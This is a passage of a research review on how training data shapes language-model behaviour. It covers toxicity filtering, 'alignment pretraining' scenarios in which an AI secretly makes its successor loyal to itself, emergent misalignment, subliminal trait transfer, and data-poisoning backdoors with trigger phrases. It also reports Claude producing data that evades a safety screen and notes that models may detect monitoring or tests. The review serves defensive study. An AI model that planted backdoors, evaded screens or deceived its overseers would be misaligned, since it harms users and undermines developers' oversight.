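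The researchers then measured GPT-2's perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. With one steering method, it roughly doubled on tweets in White-aligned English but rose 4.3-fold on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The researchers also compared pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in White-aligned English. Before steering, perplexity was already about three times higher on the African American English tweets, and very strong steering raised that ratio to almost 400. Steering that strong damages a model's predictions generally, so the ratio probably exaggerates the difference that users of a working product would notice.

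Human judges found all the detoxified models less toxic than the original. But when a prompt was in African American English, the models were more likely to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues blame the labels that all four methods relied on. People had marked comments as toxic or not, and people unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so the words for those minorities appear unusually often in comments labeled toxic. This is the same kind of label bias that skewed the hospital algorithm, and adding more comments with the same labels would not fix it. Replacing a word list with a trained classifier doesn't necessarily fix it either. A standard that requires toxicity filtering could also require developers to report how much harmless text their filter deletes in each dialect.

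### When toxic data made toxicity easier to remove

A filter with no such errors might still have a drawback. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, start from the theory that a language model stores concepts as directions in a space of numbers. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. They measure a concept's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other concept:

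$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here *v* is a unit vector in the direction of a concept. In a toy model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, patterns that were rare in training were more entangled than common ones. If toxicity is rare in a language model's training data, pushing the model away from toxicity may also push it away from unrelated concepts.

To test this on real text, they trained billion-parameter models on C4 and 4chan, an online forum known for its abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways to reduce toxicity. Steering shifts the model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction while it writes. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers in which one is preferred.

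The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. The last column shows how badly each model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better there too.

| Pretraining data | Treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
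| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
| 10% 4chan | Fine-tuning | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| C4 only | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Before treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it, but after every treatment it was the less toxic of the two. With steering, the benefit peaked when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data, then shrank. Simple classifiers could also identify toxic text more accurately from the internal numbers of a model trained on 4chan, which fits the theory.

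The benefit depends heavily on the treatment, and for supervised fine-tuning it is under three points on both tests. C4 is also an unusually clean dataset. Ordinary web text already contains some abuse, so a developer who doesn't filter it may gain little from adding 4chan data. The approach is also risky for open-weight models, because steering happens while the model runs, and anyone who downloads the model can turn it off and get the more toxic version.

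Li and colleagues also attacked the models with computer-generated prompts meant to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the other. They used only 200 prompts, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

Another option is to keep the subject matter of harmful text but change how the model meets it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and treated them according to their scores:

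- They had a language model rewrite pages scoring 1 to 3 with more context. In one example, a web page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains them to a child.
- They turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a polite refusal with reasons.
- They turned those dialogues into articles explaining why such requests are wrong.
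- They scattered a warning tag through the remaining harmful text. While writing, the model can then avoid continuations that are likely to lead to the tag.

They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them all standard safety training, after which every model refused nearly all harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which are harmless, but this undid much of the safety training. The effects of the different pretraining data appeared only after this fine-tuning.

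| Pretraining data | Harmful requests the model went along with |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | About 8% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. But the score-0 text was also less varied, which could explain the five-point difference between two small models. Adding material improved the model much more, and that result is harder to dismiss. Timing also mattered. When the researchers used the tags only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests, but its results section reports no increase.

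Maini and colleagues also propose a "data safety report card" for every new dataset, showing how its pages score and how often harmful phrases occur. The card would be a useful addition to a datasheet, but a poor test of whether a dataset is safe to train on. A dataset made only of score-0 text would get the best possible page scores, yet the model trained on such text was the least safe in their experiment.

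An inspector could also mistake the helpful additions for the harmful text they resemble. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations to test methods that trace a model's bad behaviour back to its training data. The methods did substantially worse when the harmless examples included refusals of toxic requests. A developer who relied on such a method might delete the refusals along with the unsafe examples.

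### Knowledge and tendencies

These results seem to conflict with the biology experiments, in which filtered models resisted long attempts to retrain them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the filters were meant to prevent different things. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, and a model that was never trained on those documents can't easily reconstruct the facts. Toxicity and obedience to harmful requests are tendencies that require no precise knowledge. A model that can write dialogue and follow instructions already has the skills to insult someone or start answering a criminal's question.

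To test the idea, they attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of harmful requests and answers succeeded against both, though the filtered model was slightly more resistant. The filtered model was substantially more vulnerable than the unfiltered one to prompts containing a few examples of compliance. Circuit breaking worked well as a defense for both.

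Results from other experiments are mostly consistent with this. Li and colleagues' models were fairly toxic even when trained only on C4. The image models in the earlier experiment also produced unsafe pictures, even though their training data contained no flagged images.

The distinction between facts and tendencies is still a hypothesis. The biology models had about four times as many parameters as the models in this test, and researchers evaluated them with exam questions rather than by whether they complied with requests. Nobody has filtered both kinds of material from the same data and then attacked the resulting model in the same way. Many real dangers also involve both. A convincing fraud needs a willingness to deceive and may need some knowledge of how banks check payments, and filtering might remove only the knowledge.

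Even when filtering reduces a tendency, the benefit may not last. In the image experiment, later fine-tuning on harmless pictures undid much of it.

### Text about misbehaving AI

The web is full of stories, news and research about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on this text might learn that AI systems behave this way and then do so itself when told that it is an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on about 550 billion tokens:

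- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, a keyword list removed most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other text.
- The third model learned from the unfiltered text plus artificial documents about AI systems that misbehave, which made up about 1% of the total.
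- The fourth learned from the unfiltered text plus the same proportion of documents about AI systems that behave well under pressure.

The artificial documents included news reports, textbook chapters and film plots. The researchers tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad course of action. In one, an AI designing its successor can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values. Each artificial document matched one of the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles. None matched the 1,503 drawn from textbooks, so the researchers could use these to test whether the lesson carried over to new situations.

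| Pretraining data | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Filtering changed a tendency considerably here, which fits poorly with a strict reading of the hypothesis about knowledge and tendencies. But adding good examples worked much better, and doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. Tice and colleagues point out that the good examples often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it. The filtered model had read almost nothing about AI systems in such situations, so it had no example of good behaviour to follow.

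However, the comparison favours the added documents, because the researchers wrote roughly 2,800 of them for each article scenario, while the filter removed whatever text happened to mention AI. The textbook scenarios are a fairer test, although the same AI system wrote both sets of questions. A model's choice between two written options also shows what it predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what the model would do as an agent with real tools.

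All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model made bad choices in 34% of the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The gap had narrowed from 36 points to 25, so most of the effect remained, though the prompts before and after post-training were not identical. The post-training data mostly covered misuse and toxicity rather than deception or power-seeking. Training directly against those behaviours might narrow the gap further.

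The model trained on examples of bad behaviour ended up better behaved after post-training than the model trained on unfiltered data. Tice and colleagues think this may be the effect that Li and colleagues found with 4chan data, where exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away. When Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted after post-training. A rule that counted documents about misbehaving AI would not account for when they appear in training.

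Good examples also worked when the researchers added them late. After post-training, a model that had seen them throughout its earlier training made bad choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for one that had seen them only in the final 1% of that training. A developer could therefore try this on an existing model without retraining it from scratch. The average score on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 47% with late additions and to 45% with good examples throughout. On a test of physical common sense, the score fell from 66% to 55% with good examples throughout, so the loss matters for some uses. The good examples also failed to prevent "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly.

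Filtering text about AI can still be useful. Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model detect when it is being monitored. Those descriptions contain specific facts, so removing them should work better than removing stories about evil robots.

### Bias before and after fine-tuning

Developers also try to remove bias early, hoping that every product built on the model will benefit. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that this made little difference for two kinds of classifier.

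The researchers studied RoBERTa, a pretrained language model commonly fine-tuned for specific tasks. One classifier predicted people's occupations from online biographies with pronouns such as "he" and "she" removed. It was 1.3 times as likely to correctly identify a surgeon if the original biography had used "he" rather than "she". Reducing RoBERTa's association between gender and occupation before fine-tuning barely changed this ratio. When the researchers skipped pretraining, the gaps across 28 occupations followed almost the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.93, so pretraining isn't needed to produce them.

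The other classifier flagged toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Damaging or skipping its pretraining modestly reduced its typical bias, but not its largest biases, such as the one against comments containing the word "gay".

The fine-tuning data explained much more than RoBERTa's own bias did. In the occupation data, a 10% rise in the share of women's biographies went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's chances of being classified correctly, while a large reduction in RoBERTa's bias went with a change of only 0.5%. But when Steed and colleagues evened out the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the gaps hardly changed. Equal numbers don't change how biographies describe male and female surgeons, just as balancing photos of men and women cooking left other clues to gender in the pictures.

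Other researchers have had more success with reducing bias early. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) fine-tuned a model on one task with an explicit goal of reducing bias, then fine-tuned it on another task without that goal, and found that some of the benefit could carry over. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) instead favours reducing bias at the later stage.

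For many products in 2026, the company selling them does no fine-tuning and only writes instructions for a general-purpose model. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), by researchers at Apple, found that a model's bias does carry over when it is prompted this way. On a test of working out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation between a model's original bias and its bias after prompting was at least 0.94 for gender. On a question-answering test, it was at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion. Prompts that told the model to avoid bias did not reliably help.

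The two findings are compatible. Fine-tuning can replace a model's associations with ones from the new data, while prompting does not change the model's parameters. A company that fine-tunes its own CV-screening classifier should therefore first examine its fine-tuning data, which it controls. A company that only prompts a chatbot to rank CVs has no training data of its own to clean. It can measure bias in the results, but it mostly has to rely on the chatbot's developer to reduce that bias.

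## Training data that passes inspection and still changes behaviour

Toxicity filters, hash matching and spot checks examine the content of training examples, on the assumption that a model learns harmful behaviour from examples that look harmful. Since early 2025, researchers have trained models on data that would pass most of these checks, and the models' behaviour has changed in ways that were hard to predict from the data.

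### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with insecure code that users had not asked for. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences in conversations unrelated to programming.

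Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. So the flaws in the code can't be the whole explanation. The model seems to learn something more general about the kind of assistant that would put a security hole in someone's program unasked. Later research supports this idea. Reddy and colleagues report that it found "misaligned persona" features inside such models that predict and control the misbehaviour.

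The effect also occurs in small models and with training data other than code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reproduced it in three families of models, including one model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Small models trained on the paper's three new datasets gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, compared with 6% for earlier versions. When a model was trained on bad advice about extreme sports, 90% of its misaligned answers were not about sport.

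Inspection could still catch the harmful data in these experiments. A security scanner could find the insecure code, and an experienced climber could spot the dangerous climbing advice. But a filter for toxic language would pass both, and a company might reasonably treat them as quality problems that affect only one subject. Ordinary accuracy checks on fine-tuning data may therefore prevent misbehaviour far beyond the subject being checked.

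### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Subliminal learning is harder to detect because the data may contain nothing for a reader to find. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the "student", on the lists, and it acquired the trait too. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note that a later study used the same approach to pass on skills, hidden triggers and a tendency to cheat on tasks.

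The trait transfers only if the teacher and student began as copies of the same model, with the same parameters. This suggests that the lists do not contain a message about owls that a clever enough reader could decode.

The reason for the condition is mathematical, and a simplified version is short. Suppose that giving the teacher its trait changes its parameters by a small amount Δ. On any prompt, the teacher's output now differs from the original model's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The student starts from the original parameters and adjusts them to bring its output closer to the teacher's. Under the simplest training method, its first adjustment is

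$$s = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta$$

where *η* is a small positive number. Multiplying the teacher's change by the student's shows whether they point the same way:

$$\Delta \cdot s = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student in the opposite direction, and usually moves it at least slightly in the same one. The calculation doesn't depend on the prompt's subject, so it works for lists of numbers as well as for conversations about owls. If the student starts from different parameters, a different table replaces the first *J*. The product is then no longer a square and may be negative, so there is no reason to expect the trait to transfer.

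This calculation covers one small step and gives the direction of the change but not its size, which depends partly on the training method. When Clarke and colleagues used plain gradient descent, the simplest method, their student showed no sign of the teacher's trait. The trait appeared when they used an optimiser that scales the step for each parameter separately, as developers of language models normally do.

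Many developers, including OpenAI, train new models on text that their older ones wrote. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a model and its successor share a starting point. Using an unrelated model to write the training text may not be a complete defence. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a different way of planting a trait through training data. The method worked across models, and the defences the researchers tried had little effect.

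### A few hundred documents among millions

Data poisoning is the deliberate planting of material in training data, usually to create a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean planting roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

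In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data, designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

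If 250 documents in a billion were poisoned, a random check of 4,000 items, like the one in China's standard, would have about a 0.1% chance of including any of them. A limit on the percentage of bad data doesn't help either, because the attack still works as the dataset grows and the poisoned share shrinks.

In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

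The experiment leaves out much of what a real attacker would face. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a quality filter applied to the whole dataset might well have removed documents full of gibberish. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive normal post-training. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

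In the attack described in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Diluting bad data with good data is often a safe precaution. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on subliminal learning in which the effect almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. But in their own experiments, clean data sometimes made poisoned data more effective.

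In one experiment, a teacher model told to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for users with a particular name. The same model, without that instruction, wrote lists for everyone else. None of the lists contained German. The researchers then fine-tuned student models on different mixtures of this data and asked them ordinary questions.

| Training data | German answers to users with that name | German answers to others |
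|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones | 72% | 0% |

Longer training doesn't explain the difference. A student trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still never answered in German, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

The likely explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. The name and the number task always appear together in them, so a student can associate German with the task rather than the name, and that association has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without the trait, leaving only the name to associate with German. Clarke and colleagues show that a simple regression model reproduces this pattern, though they treat the explanation as a hypothesis.

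The effect also appeared in a small image classifier and in a test of misalignment, where misaligned answers to prompts with the trigger rose from 6.7% to 15.7% after the researchers mixed in clean examples. The rate without the trigger hardly changed. Apart from the image classifier, the experiments fine-tuned only two small language models on data the researchers made for the purpose, so nobody knows how often this happens by accident.

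If it does happen, checking each source separately, as China's standard requires, would miss it. Both sets of number lists would pass. A cautious developer who trained a trial model on the suspicious source alone would also find nothing wrong, and would have to test the mixture to find the problem.

### Practising against a screen

A determined attacker can also look for data that gets past a particular filter. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to produce examples that would pass a screen like the company's own but leave a small research model misaligned after training. They report that Claude succeeded after enough attempts.

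The test deliberately favoured the attacker by letting Claude practise against the screen and leaving out Anthropic's other defences. Someone who plants a web page and waits for a crawler gets no such feedback. But a standard that required everyone to use the same public classifier would let attackers practise in the same way. A standard could instead set the performance a screen must reach and let developers keep their screens secret.

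### Predicting effects before training

If reading the data isn't enough, a developer could try to predict what a model will learn from it. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this without training. They run the original model on the dataset and average its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They then add this average, *h*, to the model's activations, *a*, while it answers test questions:

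$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha h$$

Here *α* sets the strength of the change. If the altered model starts to favour pandas, training on the data will probably have a similar effect. The researchers tried this on four datasets that shifted a model's preferences, even though neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in them. The table shows how often the model Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

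| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are good. The third has the right direction but would have left a developer badly unprepared, and the fourth is wrong. The researchers tried a range of strengths and reported the best result, which may make the method look more accurate than it is. The method took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, so it could serve as a quick early warning. But every example in these tests came from a biased source, and Wang and colleagues expect mixed datasets to be harder.

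*Alignment Forecasting*, by Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), presents a broader test of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a failure such as deception or sycophancy. A forecaster's score is how often it ranked a case where the failure appeared above one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading AI models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

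A purpose-built forecaster scored 0.80. It uses an AI system to investigate the dataset and rate how strongly and broadly the data encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines those ratings with how common the failure usually is and how prone the model already was to it. The score is impressive because the researchers tested the forecaster on datasets it had not seen and on stronger models than those in its training data. But the method depends on an AI system noticing something in the text, so it would probably fail on lists of numbers.

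Using the forecasts to filter training data has had less certain benefits. Chen and colleagues used them to remove examples from a public collection of conversations. Models trained on the rest gave fewer misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions than models trained on the full collection, but results were mixed when compared with removing the same number of examples at random. In open-ended conversations, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

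### Finding the examples responsible

Fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can also make a model more willing to help with harmful requests, as happened when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned their models on school mathematics. A small part of the data may cause most of this effect. Reddy and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 100 carefully selected harmless examples. Afterwards, more than 70% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples.

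Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain this change in *DataShield* as a general increase in compliance. Their fine-tuned model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but it had become more willing to comply overall. They measure the difference between the model's activations when it complies with a harmful request and when it refuses, then score each training example by how far it pushes the model towards compliance. A developer can then remove the highest-scoring examples before training. The method identified higher-risk and lower-risk examples in two popular datasets for three models. It measures only compliance, so it might not detect examples that make a model deceptive.

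Reddy and colleagues use gradients instead. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters. If this gradient resembles that of a harmful answer, training on the example may make such answers more likely, whatever the example is about.

They first tried to trace emergent misalignment to its source. They scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 similar examples of secure code, using the harmful answers of a model that was already misaligned. An insecure example outscored a secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, where chance would give 50%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would catch about 78% of the insecure examples for Mistral and wrongly flag 22% of the secure ones. For Qwen, it would catch 57% and wrongly flag 43%, which is too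 inaccurate for deciding which examples to delete.

The method did better as a filter. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight graphics processors. They removed the 20% most similar to unsafe answers and trained three small models on the rest. For comparison, they separately removed the 20% that a language model had judged most harmful based on the text of each example. The table shows how often an automated attack got the resulting models to answer harmful requests.

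| Model | All the data | Filtered by reading the text | Filtered by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Filtering by reading the text barely helped, while filtering by gradient reduced successful attacks for every model and mostly preserved the models' other abilities. But at least 30% of the attacks still succeeded, so the gradient filter can't replace other safeguards.

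A standard couldn't simply describe the risky examples and ban them, because the studies found different kinds of examples to be risky. Zhang and colleagues found that open-ended questions with long answers carried more risk. The earlier study with 100 examples identified lists and mathematics questions as risky. The gradient filter removed many word problems, simple coding tasks and records of programs that had crashed. A standard could require developers to run a tracing method, but the results would depend on which one they chose.

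### Recording which model wrote the data

China's requirement to record which model version wrote each AI-generated fine-tuning example is most useful against subliminal learning, because it lets a developer check whether the model that wrote the examples shares a starting point with the model being trained. If it does, the developer can use a different model to write them.

Records can't show that a teacher model has an unwanted trait, and they are only as reliable as the people who keep them. Text crawled from the web usually has no record of whether an AI system wrote it. Direct evidence is also lacking on how much even accurate records would reduce unwanted traits.

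Clarke and colleagues suggest, but did not test, stripping training examples of tags that identify the generating model before mixing sources, because a tag could become the trigger for a hidden behaviour. A developer can do this and still follow a provenance rule by storing the generating model's version in a separate file that is not used to train the student.

### Testing the trained model

Testing catches effects that nobody predicted, whatever data caused them. It works fairly well for emergent misalignment, which shows up when researchers ask a model ordinary questions unrelated to its training. A developer who fine-tunes a model for programming should therefore also test it on medical advice, money and relationships, and compare its answers with those of the original model.

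Backdoors are much harder to find. The student that answered one group of users in German did so 72% of the time, and never did so for anyone else. A tester who didn't try the right name would have given it a perfect score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

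Good records of training data can make hidden triggers easier to find. If one source in a mixture consists of legal questions in a distinctive format, a tester can ask the model unrelated questions in that format and see whether its behaviour changes. An approximate trigger may be enough to reveal the change. In Clarke and colleagues' test of misalignment, a prompt that only resembled the trigger raised the rate of misaligned answers from 5.0% to about 10%. Testers would still miss a randomly chosen trigger that an attacker had hidden in a few hundred web pages.
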